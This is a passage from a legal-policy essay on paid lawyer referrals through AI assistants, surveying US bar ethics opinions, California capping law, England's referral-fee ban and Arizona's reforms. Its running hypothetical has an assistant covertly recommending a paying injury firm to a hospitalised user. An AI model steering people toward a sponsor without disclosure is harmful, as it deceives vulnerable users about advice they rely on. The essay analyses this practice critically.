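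The software's lack of information about the payment would not excuse the operator either. A model could praise Marlow because of how the operator tuned it, without any record of the deal in the conversation. The people who arranged the deal would then be responsible for the deception, as Barrett was for the hospital scheme. At a minimum, an operator that invites people to rely on its assistant for advice owes them a duty not to secretly sell the choice of where that advice sends them.

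In California this may be a legal duty as well as a moral one. The definition of a capper includes corporations, so an AI company can be one without a law licence. It is harder to say whether the company acts as the law firm's agent, which the statute defines as someone who "represents another in dealings with" third persons. The company hardly fits that definition if it only rents Marlow space for a labelled box, but it fits much better if it takes Marlow's money to persuade injured users to call the firm. A court would still have to decide whether wording the legislature adopted with human recruiters in mind extends to software.

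If it does, and the court counts each conversation as a separate violation, an operator that steered 1,000 users to Marlow would owe at least $5 million under SB 37. The legislature exempted media that display lawyers' ads from its rules on what those ads may contain, but that exemption does not cover capping.

A paid handoff raises a separate problem under the same California law, which requires State Bar certification for anyone who operates even partly to refer potential clients to lawyers. Lawyers may advertise jointly without certification if the ad names the firms and the client chooses which to contact. A button marked "Connect me with a lawyer" names no firm, so an operator that used it to pass the woman to Marlow would seem to need certification.

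The remaining option is for the assistant to say "Marlow pays us to recommend it" and then recommend it. That removes the secrecy, but it works less well for an assistant than it would have for Cooper. Glass could have thrown away the card and still accepted the prayer, because the two were easy to tell apart. The assistant's advice not to sign yet and its advice to call Marlow arrive in the same paragraph, and both help Marlow, which earns nothing if the user signs the release. A careful reader who learns of the payment has reason to doubt both. If she then dismisses the whole reply as a sales pitch and takes the $8,000, the disclosure will have led her to ignore the advice she most needed, which was not to sign yet.

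## Paid online matching services: when a listing becomes a recommendation

Barrett hid what he paid Cooper for, but many websites that match people with lawyers take the lawyers' money openly. For more than twenty years, bar ethics committees have been deciding which of these sites a lawyer may pay. A typical site asks a visitor where she lives and what kind of lawyer she wants, then passes her inquiry to lawyers who subscribe. The trade calls the inquiry a lead, and the site's owner is a lead generator.

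The committees start from Rule 7.2(b), under which a lawyer may buy advertising but not recommendations. Since 2015 New York's official comment on its version of the rule has let a lawyer pay for leads if the seller does not recommend the lawyer, share the lawyer's fees, interfere with the lawyer's judgment or mislead anyone. The comment also bars a lawyer from paying a seller that gives people reason to think the seller is recommending the lawyer, is not being paid by the lawyer, or "has analyzed a person's legal problems" in deciding who gets the lead. Illinois has nearly the same comment.

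The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1131* (2017) approved a simple matching service. The visitor enters her contact details, location and area of law. The service picks a lawyer by a neutral method such as order of registration, tells her how it picks, and sends that lawyer her details. The lawyer pays a fixed amount per month or per lead, whether or not she hires him. The service must make clear that lawyers pay to take part, that it has checked little more than their licences, and that its choice does not mean the lawyer is right for her. The opinion partly overruled the ethics committee's 2012 decision, which had forbidden a fixed fee for each introduction.

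The part about analysing a person's problem goes back to the New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 799* (2006), which gives the example of someone who describes a slip and fall on a website's form. If the site works out that she needs an injury lawyer and recommends one, it has gone beyond listing lawyers. If she selects "personal injury" herself and searches a directory, it hasn't, even if the same lawyer comes up. The distinction matters because someone whose problem the site has diagnosed will naturally think the name came from the diagnosis.

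### Vouching for a lawyer without saying so

Avvo, an online company, sold legal services at fixed prices. A client could choose a lawyer from a list or ask for a call from the first one available. Avvo did not ask about her case or suggest a particular lawyer, and it reshuffled the list at least once an hour. In these respects it seemed similar to the service the committee had just approved. But Avvo also rated lawyers from 1 ("Extreme Caution") to 10 ("Superb"), advertised that it worked only with "highly qualified" lawyers, and refunded dissatisfied clients.

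The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1132* (2017) concluded that Avvo was recommending all its participating lawyers, so lawyers could not pay its marketing fee. Avvo's website carried a warning that a rating was not an endorsement, but the committee gave more weight to the combination of ratings, boasts and refund. In 2010, by contrast, a Connecticut grievance committee had dismissed complaints against lawyers who used two bankruptcy websites, partly because the sites carried disclaimers, but those sites had not endorsed anyone.

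Avvo took no money for its ratings, and the committee accepted that a lawyer may quote a genuine magazine rating in an advertisement. But the committee treated Avvo differently because Avvo profited when clients hired the lawyers it had rated. An honest opinion can therefore become a paid recommendation if whoever gives it earns money when the listener acts on it.

The committee has since applied this reasoning to services that look more like a chat assistant. In the New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 1267* (2024), people sent a text message or opened a chat box, chose an area of law and got a lawyer whom the site described as carefully vetted and top-flight. The committee considered this a recommendation. The site's part-owner was a lawyer, so he also broke the rules by inducing other lawyers to pay for the recommendations. In the association's *Ethics Opinion 1271* (2024), lawyers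 bid for work and the client picked the winner, but the site was still recommending the lawyers because it claimed to have assessed their skill at drafting contracts.

The line between a listing and a recommendation is not always easy to predict. The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1213* disapproved of a service that matched drivers with lawyers who supposedly had a great record in the court handling the ticket. Yet in the Association's advice column *Using a Lawyer Matching Service*, published the same year (2021), two practising lawyers considered an algorithm that chose the "best local traffic lawyer" partly by success rate. They thought paying for it was more likely to count as advertising. It is hard to see how a service could call someone the best local lawyer without recommending him.

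A service can vouch for a lawyer without describing him. In the Illinois State Bar Association's *Opinion No. 25-02* (2025), clients with traffic tickets or minor criminal charges paid a service a fixed fee, which it refunded if "we don't win your case". The association's committee reasoned that no service could afford this guarantee if many clients lost, so the offer implied that the service had found a lawyer with the skill to win. The guarantee was also misleading because clients might think that the lawyer would lose money if they lost. In fact, he kept his share and the service paid for the refund.

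### Where the states disagree

Texas moved from a ban to conditional permission within a year. Its ethics committee had told lawyers in August 2005 not to pay for-profit sites that forward inquiries. While the committee was reconsidering, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sent it *Comments on a Request for Ethics Opinion Regarding Online Attorney Matching Programs* (2006). They argued that matching sites make it easier to compare lawyers and so push lawyers to compete. They cited two studies in which people who bought cars through a similar online service paid about 2% less for the same car. The staff knew of no consumer complaints in Texas. They described the sites as a "conduit" through which lawyers present themselves, but conceded in a footnote that a referral service could mislead people about lawyers' qualifications or steer them according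 to fees.

Two months later, the Professional Ethics Committee for the State Bar of Texas issued *Opinion Number 573* (2006). It allows a Texas lawyer to join a matching service if computers choose the lawyers "without exercise of any discretion" and if users understand that only paying lawyers will reply and that the service makes no claims about their quality. The fee must be reasonable for advertising. The service must not divide areas and specialities so finely that it in effect assigns each kind of client to one lawyer. The lawyer's first message must disclose that it is an advertisement and that the lawyer paid to take part. The lawyer may not telephone until the client asks.

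The Illinois State Bar Association's *Lawyer participating in for-profit client matching service* (2022) follows the Texas reasoning but warns that a service might become a prohibited one if lawyers could pay extra to make its algorithm show them to more clients. The Professional Ethics Committee for the State Bar of Texas had mentioned that some online directories rank lawyers partly by what they pay, but it did not object, because people know that a directory isn't recommending anyone. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, New York's test forbids any preference for lawyers who pay the service more.

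Michigan is stricter. The State Bar of Michigan's *R-25* (2018) examined two matching businesses, one much like Avvo and the other taking about 7.5% of each legal fee. It classed both as referral services even though clients made the final choice. Michigan lawyers may join a referral service only if it is registered and not-for-profit. Both businesses charged according to the lawyer's fee, so it is somewhat unclear whether the opinion covers a simple directory that charges a flat price.

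California and Texas define "referral" differently. LegalMatch, a matching website, sued a lawyer, Dorian Jackson, for unpaid subscription fees. Jackson argued that the contract was unenforceable because the State Bar had not certified LegalMatch as a referral service. The trial court sided with LegalMatch because its software exercised no judgment about anyone's legal problem; visitors could type gibberish into some of the boxes and still get a match.

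In *Jackson v. LegalMatch.com* (2019), the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision. It held that a referral means sending a potential client to a lawyer, whether or not anyone has considered her case, and that no disclaimer changes this. California's legislature had passed the law to control a business close to ambulance chasing, and the court recalled an old complaint that ambulance chasers sought the lawyer who would pay most rather than the most competent one. The court also noted that LegalMatch limited the number of lawyers who could subscribe in each area to keep the business profitable. Jackson had to wait for a place on the list for wills and trusts.

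This decision leaves paid matching legal, but the matcher needs a certificate and must meet minimum standards, including malpractice insurance for every lawyer it refers people to, according to the State Bar of California's *File a Lawyer Referral Service Complaint*. The State Bar later sued LegalMatch, which argued that the certification law violates free speech. A court rejected one version of that argument but gave LegalMatch leave to amend it, according to CPIL, a public-interest law centre at the University of San Diego.

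The states disagree partly because their rules have different purposes. Texas and New York look at whether a lawyer has paid for praise, while California looks at whether a business that sends clients to lawyers has accepted supervision. California's approach suits AI assistants better because an operator can send thousands of people to a law firm without praising it, and because certification puts obligations on the operator as well as the firm.

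### What the fee rewards

Suppose two injury lawyers buy leads from the same service. Lawyer A pays $50 for each lead, while Lawyer B pays $600 only when a lead hires him. If one lead in ten becomes a client, a lead sent to B earns the service $60 on average, close to the $50 it earns from A.

Now suppose the service persuades more people to hire by telling them that their lawyer "gets results" and sending a reminder an hour later. Two leads in ten hire. A still pays $50 per lead, but a lead sent to B brings in $120 on average, up from $60. Each percentage point added to B's hiring rate earns the service another $6 per lead. The service therefore has a reason to press B's leads harder and to send him more of them, whether or not he is the better lawyer.

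A fixed price per lead reduces this motive but does not remove it, because the service can still persuade more visitors to become leads. The next table shows a month in which 1,000 people visit, 100 ask for contact and 10 hire. It assumes any extra leads hire at the usual rate.

| How lawyers pay | Ordinary month | Twice as many visitors become leads | Twice as many leads hire |
|---|---|---|---|
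| $5,000 a month | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $50 per lead | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| $600 per client | $6,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 3% of a $20,000 legal fee | $6,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |

A percentage fee also lets the service earn more by steering people toward expensive work. Avvo did not charge a fixed percentage, but its fee rose with the price, from $10 on a $39 service to $40 on a $149 service and $400 on a $2,995 service. It told the New York committee that expensive services cost more to advertise and support. That may well be true, but Avvo still took in forty times as much from the $2,995 service as from the $39 one.

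Three New Jersey Supreme Court committees concluded in *Lawyers Participating in Impermissible Lawyer Referral Services* (2017) that Avvo's charge was both a payment for referrals and a share of legal fees. They did so even though they found no interference with the lawyers' independent judgment, according to the ABA Journal's *'Marketing fees' paid to Avvo violate New Jersey lawyer conduct rules*. Avvo closed its legal services business after the opinion could no longer be appealed, according to *Online Attorney Referrals After Avvo Legal Services*, a blog post by the software vendor PartnerVine, though a change of ownership may also have contributed.

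Lawyers in New Jersey may pay per lead but not per client, and some sellers have tried to pass off client referrals as leads. *Lawyers Shall Not Pay For Client Referrals* (Opinion 741), issued by committees of the New Jersey Supreme Court, examines a company that emailed lawyers a price list of injured people. A person harmed by 3M earplugs cost at least $500, and one whose eyesight was damaged by the drug Elmiron cost $1,800. The company advertised that 86% of its leads hired the lawyer. At that rate, $1,800 per lead is about $2,093 per client, and the lawyer takes so little risk that he or she is really buying clients. The committees therefore told lawyers to judge such offers by the hiring rate, the price and the contract rather than by what the seller calls them.

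The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1279* (2025) rejected a similarly disguised payment for referrals. A lawyer wanted to pay friends and relatives a flat fee for filing forms in each case they sent him. The committee regarded the paid work as the reward for the referral, even though someone had to file the forms.

Success-based fees have a reasonable defence. A small firm that cannot afford $50 for each of ten leads, nine of which go nowhere, may be able to pay $600 once it has a client. And a service that earns nothing from a bad match has some reason to find a lawyer who will take the case. The legal scholars Barton and Rhode think that many of the bar's rulings against online services respond to lawyers' fears for their independence and income, and that most consumers gain from the new services. According to New York Legal Ethics' *NYCLA Report Encourages Legal Matching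 Services*, a New York County bar report would permit for-profit matching if services disclosed their criteria and did not use "pay-to-play" ratings.

However, Lawyer B pays the service when the client signs, so the fee rewards the service for getting her to hire him, regardless of how well he then handles her claim. A fee that depended on the outcome would give the service more reason to care about his work, but it would normally be a share of the legal fee, which Rule 5.4 forbids. A fee per signature also rewards the service for pressuring clients to sign, and that pressure is especially hard to resist for an injured person who finds it difficult to compare lawyers. The objection to such a fee is therefore stronger when the client is in a hospital ward than when the client is a company looking for a contract lawyer.

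### Does software exercise discretion?

The Professional Ethics Committee for the State Bar of Texas tolerated automated matching because it differs from a traditional telephone referral service. There, a staff member listens to the caller, decides what sort of problem she has and reads out a name, usually the next on a list. But the staff member could choose someone else, and callers often take the name as a recommendation. The committee imagined a program that sends every inquiry about, for example, injuries in Houston to every subscribing injury lawyer there. Nobody can use such a program to favour a friend, and a user who has chosen from two menus has little reason to think that anyone has assessed her case.

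Even simple software can allow favouritism. LegalMatch's program limited the number of subscribers for the sake of profit, and Illinois worried about programs that a lawyer could influence by paying more. In both cases, someone at the company exercises discretion in advance by setting the rules.

The argument is much weaker when the matcher is a language model that works from the user's own account. Instead of ticking boxes, the woman in the hospital bed writes that a car hit her yesterday and that the insurer wants her signature this week. The model determines that she has an injury claim, the same kind of judgment that the staff member in Texas and the website in New York's slip-and-fall example made. It may then estimate how badly she is hurt, how urgent the matter is and what the claim is worth before it selects a firm. She would correctly think that the firm's name came from an analysis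 of her problem.

The Illinois State Bar Association treated a system that makes matches "without human intervention" as one that exercises no discretion. Its committee was writing six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, about software that sorted questionnaires by field of law and location. Read literally, the phrase also covers a language model, and an operator could argue that a model is still a computer program. But that reading would let an operator train a model to favour whichever firm paid most, as long as no employee touched an individual match. The committee's warning about extra fees shows that it did not mean to allow that.

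New York's requirement that selection be "transparent and mechanical" is also a problem. An operator can explain a rotation in one sentence, and an auditor can check it. A model's choice among twelve firms may depend on small differences in how the woman describes the crash, and ChatGPT's product picks already vary a lot when someone repeats a question. The operator certainly couldn't call such a choice mechanical and may not be able to explain it.

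The model could do less and still be useful. It could reply, "This sounds like a personal injury claim in Cook County. Is that right?" Once the user confirms, a simple program could show her every participating firm or take the next one in turn. The model would help her fill in the form but not choose her lawyer. A strict reader of the slip-and-fall example might still object that the software has diagnosed her problem. But she can see and correct the diagnosis, and nothing else she wrote affects the choice of firm.

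The committee approved a bolder service in the New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 1294* (2026). Employees use a platform to record their experiences at work. With their consent, an algorithm scores the entries and identifies possible legal claims, such as discrimination. Employment lawyers see the anonymized entries and scores, and use purchased credits to request contact with a user. The platform tells the user that a lawyer would like to speak with her and asks whether it may share her name. The first lawyer to respond generally gets the introduction. The committee set three conditions: the platform must choose the lawyer by neutral criteria that it explains, state that it endorses nobody, and charge a fee that does not depend on whether she hires the lawyer or on the lawyer's fee.

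This is hard to reconcile with the comment about analysing a person's legal problems, which the committee quoted but did not discuss on this point. The best explanation is that the algorithm determines only whether lawyers hear about the worker. Which of them she meets depends on how quickly they respond, so the analysis does not affect the choice of lawyer. But a worker who learns that an employment lawyer has read her entries and wants to talk will probably conclude that she has a good case. The platform shows the score to the lawyers but not to her, though she could use it to decide whether to say yes.

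The payment terms are better than Lawyer B's. The lawyer pays the same number of credits for each request, whatever the score and even if the worker refuses, so the platform gains nothing directly by pressing her to agree. It could still sell more credits by flagging more entries as possible claims.

### Who may see her story

A lawyer who buys a lead is partly buying information about a person. Under Rule 1.18, lawyers owe a duty of confidentiality to a "prospective client", someone who consults a lawyer about possibly hiring them. New York and Illinois disagree about when a user of a matching service becomes a prospective client.

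The New York State Bar Association reasoned that when the platform for employees collects a user's information, it is in effect acting as the agent of the lawyer who eventually contacts her. The user is therefore a prospective client, and the platform needs her informed consent before it shows her entries to anyone. Before she writes anything confidential, the platform must tell her in a conspicuous notice, not just in its terms and conditions, that many lawyers will see an anonymized version, that one of them may follow up, and how it will choose that lawyer.

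On solicitation, the committee decided that the platform does not act for the lawyer when it passes on his request to talk, because the user has in effect asked for that message. Yet the committee treated the platform as acting for the lawyer when it gathers the user's story. These conclusions are consistent only if the user understood from the beginning what she was asking for, which is a good reason to insist on the notice.

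In Illinois, a user does not become a prospective client merely because a matching service sends her information to lawyers. An Illinois State Bar Association committee examined a service that warned users not to include anything confidential or incriminating, and it thought such warnings helped. These warnings help the lawyer more than the user, who may not know which details are harmful.

Suppose an operator sends the woman's story, without her name, to twenty injury firms. The story mentions that she is behind on her rent and is tempted to take the $8,000. One of the firms also works for the driver's insurer and recognizes her from the date and the offer. In Illinois, that firm would owe her no duty under Rule 1.18 merely because it received the story. In New York, the lawyer who eventually contacts her owes her a duty, but it is less clear whether the other nineteen firms do. The New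 York State Bar Association warned that a lawyer who learns something significantly harmful to her might have to stop representing an existing client on the other side.

A general assistant would have trouble meeting New York's timing requirement. The notice must come before the user gives confidential information, but this woman described her injuries and the offer before anyone mentioned passing them to a lawyer. An operator could leave the earlier conversation out of the referral and start with a short draft message that she could edit before it was sent. The operator would also have to show her who would receive the message.

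### The four designs under the test

Marlow's separate ad most easily satisfies the rules. It carries the firm's name, the reply above it does not recommend the firm, and Marlow pays for a click whether or not the woman hires it. California requires no certification for such an ad. OpenAI's system reads her conversation to choose the ad, so software has analysed her problem in a sense, but it does not send her inquiry to anyone. The ad comes closer to being a recommendation if the assistant introduces it with its own sentence, as Copilot does, because "Since you were hurt in a crash, Marlow may be able to help" sounds like the result of an analysis.

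For paid placement, the wording around the list matters as much as the list. In Texas, a directory that ranks firms by payment can be acceptable because its users know what a directory is. The woman asked for advice, though, and the three firms appear right after a good answer about her release. Without a label, she would probably assume that the assistant had picked them on merit, or at least that nobody had paid. Under the New York and Illinois comments, a lawyer may not pay to create that impression. A list labeled "These firms pay to appear here, and we have not assessed them" would have a fair chance of being allowed in several states, especially if every firm paid the same and the order rotated. Selling Marlow the top position would be riskier, given the warning from Illinois.

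The paid recommendation breaks the rules however Marlow pays for it. The rulings on Avvo and the bidding site show that neither a disclaimer nor the user's freedom to choose another firm would make the praise acceptable. The Avvo ruling is also a problem for an operator that never sells its opinions. If the assistant honestly praised Marlow and the operator separately charged Marlow for leads, the operator would be profiting from its own rating, as Avvo did. ChatGPT readily recommends specific products when people ask. The operator of an assistant that does this could not easily sell leads to lawyers unless the assistant stopped giving opinions about the lawyers who buy them.

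In the first version of the paid handoff, Marlow pays $300 for the woman's details. This could count as a genuine price for a lead, because it is below the lowest price on the New Jersey company's list and does not depend on her hiring the firm. The button is the weak point, because "Connect me with a lawyer" suggests that someone will choose a lawyer for her, when only Marlow can receive her details. Arizona's bar has allowed an advertising site to list a single paying lawyer for each postal code if it labels the listing as advertising and implies no endorsement, but Texas objects to limits that tie a type of client to one firm. At the least, the button should read "Send my details to Marlow Injury Law, which pays us for them". Even then, the operator might need certification in California, because it would still be sending her to a lawyer.

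If she also asks for a phone call, the clerk may call the ward ten minutes later, because the New York State Bar Association does not regard a requested call as solicitation. Tapping a button with no mention of a phone call would not count as asking for one.

In the second version, a program run by Marlow takes over the conversation, so the woman is consulting a law firm whether or not she realizes it. The operator has to tell her so before she types anything more. The operator's servers may also store everything she writes to the firm. The Illinois State Bar Association decided that a lawyer who talks to clients on a platform the referral service monitors breaks the duty of confidentiality unless the clients have given informed consent. Marlow would need either a firm commitment from the operator not to read these messages or use them to choose later ads, or the woman's informed consent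 to that access.

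## Banning or permitting referral fees: England and Wales, and Arizona

England and Wales have more direct experience of how paid referrals affect clients than American ethics committees, which have mostly had to predict the effects. Solicitors, the lawyers who deal directly with clients there, could pay for referrals from March 2004. Parliament banned the payments in personal injury work from April 2013. Arizona moved in the opposite direction in January 2021, when it dropped its ban on sharing legal fees with nonlawyers and loosened its rule on paying for recommendations.

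### From £250 to £800 a case

Claims management companies, insurers and some trade unions charged English solicitors for referrals. Claims management companies advertise for injured people and pass their claims to law firms. Insurers could easily find people to refer because drivers report crashes to them. One group of solicitors said that within an hour of such a report, a law firm would contact everyone who was hurt. The firm had to tell clients in writing what it had paid for them, but the group said it very rarely did.

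The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, put the typical fee for an injury case at about £250 in 2004 and £800 in 2010 in its *Referral fees, referral arrangements and fee sharing* (2010). For his *Review of Civil Litigation Costs* (2010), Jackson, a senior judge, surveyed solicitors at a seminar in Birmingham, who reported fees from £250 to £900. He found that in simple road accident cases the referrer often got more than half of what the solicitor earned. Commissions involving medical experts, car hire companies and others could bring the total for one accident to £1,500, according to the Law Gazette.

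### The argument for paying a go-between

Most injured people have no lawyer to call. In a government survey that the Legal Services Board cites, 49% of people with an accident or injury claim first heard of their legal provider through another organisation, and only 4% came from a household that had used the provider before. Claims companies told Jackson that the average person lacks the confidence to approach a solicitor and finds it easier to talk to a claims company. The companies spent an estimated £35 million to £40 million a year on marketing between 2005 and 2008, which they could afford because law firms paid for the clients it brought in. The Board's economists, Charles River Associates, concluded that this marketing led people to bring valid claims they would not otherwise have made.

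The Office of Fair Trading, then the competition regulator, made a different argument for referral fees. An injured person hires a lawyer perhaps once in her life and can't easily judge the work, but a company that refers thousands of claims can learn which firms are good. It can also bargain with them, and a firm that handles a case badly may lose future referrals.

The Legal Services Board found no evidence that rising referral fees had made injury work worse or more expensive. Success rates had stayed fairly constant and compensation had gone up. Over 90% of clients who came through a go-between were satisfied, about the same as other clients. Estate agents often take referral fees on home sales, and firms that paid these fees charged buyers and sellers an average of £543, compared with £687 at firms that did not. This was possibly because a steady flow of work let them invest in technology.

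However, client satisfaction is weak evidence of how well an injury claim was handled. Someone who accepts £6,000 for a claim worth £9,000 may be delighted because she has no way of knowing it was worth more. The success rates and compensation figures are better evidence, but they don't show what the same clients would have received from a firm that paid no referral fee.

In May 2011 the Legal Services Board decided to continue allowing referral fees but require more openness about them (*Regulation of referral fees for legal services*, 2011). It had earlier proposed that the lawyer tell each client who received the fee, what it was for, how much it was in pounds, and that she could shop around. The Board thought it best for the client to learn this when the go-between first referred her, but it had no authority over go-betweens, so it left the task to the lawyer. A bar authority that wanted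 an AI assistant to disclose a paid referral would have the same difficulty.

### Jackson's case for a ban

Jackson accepted that a referrer could in theory match clients with good lawyers, but he concluded from the evidence he received that in very many cases the referrer simply sold the claim to the highest bidder. Injured clients in England generally did not pay their solicitor's costs, which the losing side usually paid or the solicitor absorbed. Firms therefore competed over how much they would pay the referrer, without pressure from clients to keep prices low.

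In many smaller cases the rules also fixed what a winning solicitor could recover from the other side. If that sum is £1,500, a firm that pays £250 for the claim has £1,250 left to run the case, while a firm that pays £800 has £700. The firm with less money can spend less time on the file, give it to someone junior or settle early. Jackson heard complaints about all three. One specialist firm said it often took over serious injury cases from solicitors chosen by insurers, and that in a surprising number of them nobody had visited the client, who was often in hospital in the early stages.

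He also objected on principle to treating injured people as a commodity, which he thought "offensive and wrong", and noted that claims companies described strong cases as "oven ready". He did not believe that people had lacked access to justice before 2004. They could find solicitors through the internet or the profession's own advertising, and insurers confirmed that they would keep referring customers without a fee, though they expected to raise premiums.

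Much of Jackson's evidence came from people with a stake in the outcome. In a survey of injury barristers, whose own rules forbade referral fees, 255 wanted to abolish the fees for solicitors and 39 did not. Some insurers that earned money from referrals also wanted a ban, but insurers paid the legal costs of successful claimants and stood to gain if those costs fell. But even the Board's consumer advisers, who opposed a ban, worried about closed auctions in which work went to the firm that paid most. Both sides accepted that firms bid for work, but they disagreed about how much this hurt clients.

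Jackson's fallback proposal, a £200 cap on referral fees, deserves more attention than it gets. If one firm would pay £800 for a claim and a better firm would pay £500, an auction sends the client to the worse firm. Under the cap, both firms offer £200, so the referrer has no financial reason to prefer either. Firms might then compete with favours, as some already did by giving trade unions free legal work, so a cap would also need a rule against such favours.

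### What Parliament banned

Section 56 of the *Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012* bars "regulated persons", including solicitors and claims management companies, from paying or accepting payment for referring an injury or death claim. Payment includes a benefit to a third party, but not reasonable hospitality. According to the Act's official notes, firms cannot avoid the ban by calling the fee payment for a connected claim, such as one for a hire car. Regulators enforce the ban, whereas California prosecutes capping as a crime.

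A referral is defined narrowly, as somebody other than the client providing information that a lawyer would need to make her an offer. If Marlow were an English firm and paid the assistant's operator for the woman's name, number and account of the crash, it would break the law. The operator would too if it counted as a regulated person.

Read literally, section 56 covers the sale of the woman's details but seems not to cover a paid recommendation. When the assistant tells her to call Marlow first, it gives her information about Marlow, and Marlow learns about her only when she rings. The gap is understandable, because Parliament was dealing with companies that traded in claims. But a legislature that copied the English wording to control AI assistants would miss paid recommendations, the design most likely to mislead users.

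### How firms adapted

Claims companies had told Jackson that a ban would lead to disguised fees, which had existed before 2004. In May 2010 the Legal Services Board's economists had also warned that regulation could bring back "creative schemes", according to New Law Journal's *Referral fees do not harm clients, says LSB* (2010).

Nine weeks after the ban began, the head of the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) said that "quite a number" of the arrangements it had investigated broke the ban, according to the news site Legal Futures. Other firms complied with the ban but broke other rules. The Law Gazette reported that an SRA review of the first six months found some firms had agreed with a go-between to deduct money from clients' damages, and some had sent clients to other services against their interests. Such a deduction may be worse for the client than the old referral fee, which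 came out of the solicitor's income.

The SRA's *Personal injury thematic review* found that 78% of firms visited after the ban still had referral arrangements, and 48% had them with claims management companies. The SRA established a breach at only one firm and referred one more for possible breaches. In the Ministry of Justice's *Post-Implementation Review of Part 2 of LASPO* (2019), most of those who answered a question on this thought similar behaviour continued under names such as marketing or subscription fees. Some also reported higher commissions on rehabilitation, expert reports and hire cars. The SRA told the Ministry that firms could build lawful marketing schemes because the Act bans "relatively specific activities".

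Law firms can market themselves jointly without paying a disguised referral fee. If ten firms share the cost of a television advertisement and callers choose among them, nobody has sold a caller. It becomes hard to tell joint marketing from selling referrals when one company runs the advertisement, takes the calls and divides them among the firms according to what each contributed.

An insurer that owns a law firm can send its customers there and take the profit instead of a referral fee. England also lets people who are not lawyers own law firms, through licensed "alternative business structures". By 2017, 105 of the 572 that the SRA had licensed did injury work, according to Legal Futures' *SRA receives 300 complaints in two years about PI firms*. During a Scottish review of legal costs, several respondents feared that insurers and claims companies would set up firms in England to profit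 from referrals in this way, the Law Gazette reported.

Scotland decided against a ban on referral fees. It already had a professional rule against solicitors sharing fees with nonlawyers, but solicitors "regularly circumvented" it and nobody much wanted to enforce it, according to Gilg in *Scotland's Jackson decides against referral fee ban*.

### Did the ban help clients?

The Ministry of Justice concluded in 2019 that legal costs in injury and clinical negligence cases had fallen by roughly 8% to 10% in real terms. That figure covers several reforms, because the Act that banned referral fees also changed who paid for lawyers' success fees and for insurance against losing. Either change could have reduced costs without the ban. Apart from the clinical negligence cases, the injury claims in the study were all worth more than £25,000, whereas the standard £800 fee applied mainly to smaller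 claims. Damages in the sample also fell, so lower costs did not necessarily leave clients better off.

There are some signs that people complied. The share of audits in which claims companies received a warning over referral fees fell from 7.3% in 2015–16 to 2.4% in 2017–18, though the Ministry reported concern that such statistics miss fees paid under other names. The SRA received 88 reports of prohibited fees in the two years to September 2017. It has also won cases, including one in which a tribunal fined two Manchester solicitors who had paid banned fees and blamed the SRA's guidance for being unhelpful, according to Legal Futures' *PI solicitors who breached referral fee ban tried to blame SRA*.

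The number of court claims fell slightly after the reforms. The government took this as a sign of fewer weak claims and no serious loss of access to justice. But the total doesn't show how many people dropped bad claims and how many had good claims but never found a lawyer, and the access argument is about the second group.

The Legal Services Board preferred to permit referral fees and require disclosure, an approach that still applies to many other kinds of claim. The SRA's *High-volume consumer claims thematic review* (2025) covered firms that handle large numbers of claims over matters such as mis-sold car finance, diesel emissions and flight delays. The SRA visited 25 firms, 21 of which had referral arrangements, and read two client files at each. On 12 of the 50 files, the firm had not given the client the required disclosure of the referrer's financial interest. At most 42 files could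 have involved a referrer, because four firms had no referral arrangements, so at least 29% of referred clients were not properly told.

The SRA had chosen firms with outside funding and referral arrangements, so the rate across all firms may be lower. But the Board had already found poor compliance in 2010, the year before it chose disclosure over a ban. Twenty of the 21 firms knew that referrers had to find clients in ways that complied with the SRA's rules, yet only a third could explain what those rules were.

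England's experience supports both Jackson's claim that firms bid for injured clients and the claims companies' prediction that a ban would lead to workarounds. It does not establish that the ban improved the service clients received or kept many people from finding a lawyer.

### Arizona's permission

Arizona's supreme court, which regulates lawyers in the state, repealed its version of Rule 5.4. It also licenses law firms with nonlawyer owners, which both Arizona and England call "alternative business structures". In most American states, Marlow could not give an assistant's operator a tenth of its $20,000 fee. In Arizona, Rule 5.4 no longer prohibits this, although Marlow still may not mislead clients or solicit them in person.

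The change also opens the route that English insurers were said to be taking. An operator could in principle seek a licence to own an Arizona injury firm and have its assistant recommend that firm. The operator would receive no referral fee, but it would profit from the recommendation as it would if Marlow were paying. A rule about sponsored referrals should therefore cover firms the operator owns as well as firms that pay it.

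Complaint figures are a limited way to judge a reform like Arizona's because they mostly reflect harm that clients notice. English regulators received only 12 complaints about referral fees or fee sharing in house purchases over ten years. But according to the Legal Services Board, lawyers and estate agents persistently failed to disclose the fees during that period, and clients can't complain about fees they don't know exist. Molly Glass, for example, was content with Barrett's firm until she learned what its chaplain had been doing.

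Suppose an Arizona firm buys the woman's case and settles it quickly for $45,000, when a more patient firm would have obtained $60,000. After paying a third to her lawyer, she has $30,000 instead of $40,000. She is pleased because the insurer first offered her $8,000, so she files no complaint and complaint statistics miss the loss. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare what clients with similar injuries kept after fees when their cases were sold and when they were not. The researcher would also have to separate the effect of paid referrals from that of nonlawyer ownership, which Arizona allowed at the same time.

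Arizona shows that a US state can lift both restrictions and keep its rules on deception and solicitation. We cannot tell from the rule change alone whether more injured people found a lawyer, or whether those who did got a good one.

### How much of this carries over to assistants

English claims companies earned part of their fee by finding people through television advertising and telephone lines, and some of those people would never have claimed otherwise. The woman in the hospital bed has already described the crash to the assistant, and it costs the operator almost nothing to tell her that a lawyer could read the release. The access argument is therefore a good reason to let law firms pay for outreach, but a weaker reason to let them pay an assistant's operator to name a firm.

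It still has some force, because finding the right lawyer takes more work than telling someone to get one. An operator would have to keep track of which firms near the hospital take crash cases, have time for a new client and speak her language. Without income from referrals, the operator might not do that work.

Whether firms would cover the referral fee by spending less on service depends on how large it is relative to their own fee. American injury clients usually pay their lawyer a share of what they recover, so they have more reason than English clients to care about price, if they have time to compare. If Marlow paid $300 for the woman's details, it would be spending 1.5% of a $20,000 fee, which is unlikely to change how it runs her case. If only one such inquiry in ten became a client, the cost would be $3,000 per client, or 15%. Bidding could raise that cost, as it did in England,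 and the firms that skimped most on their cases could afford the highest bids.

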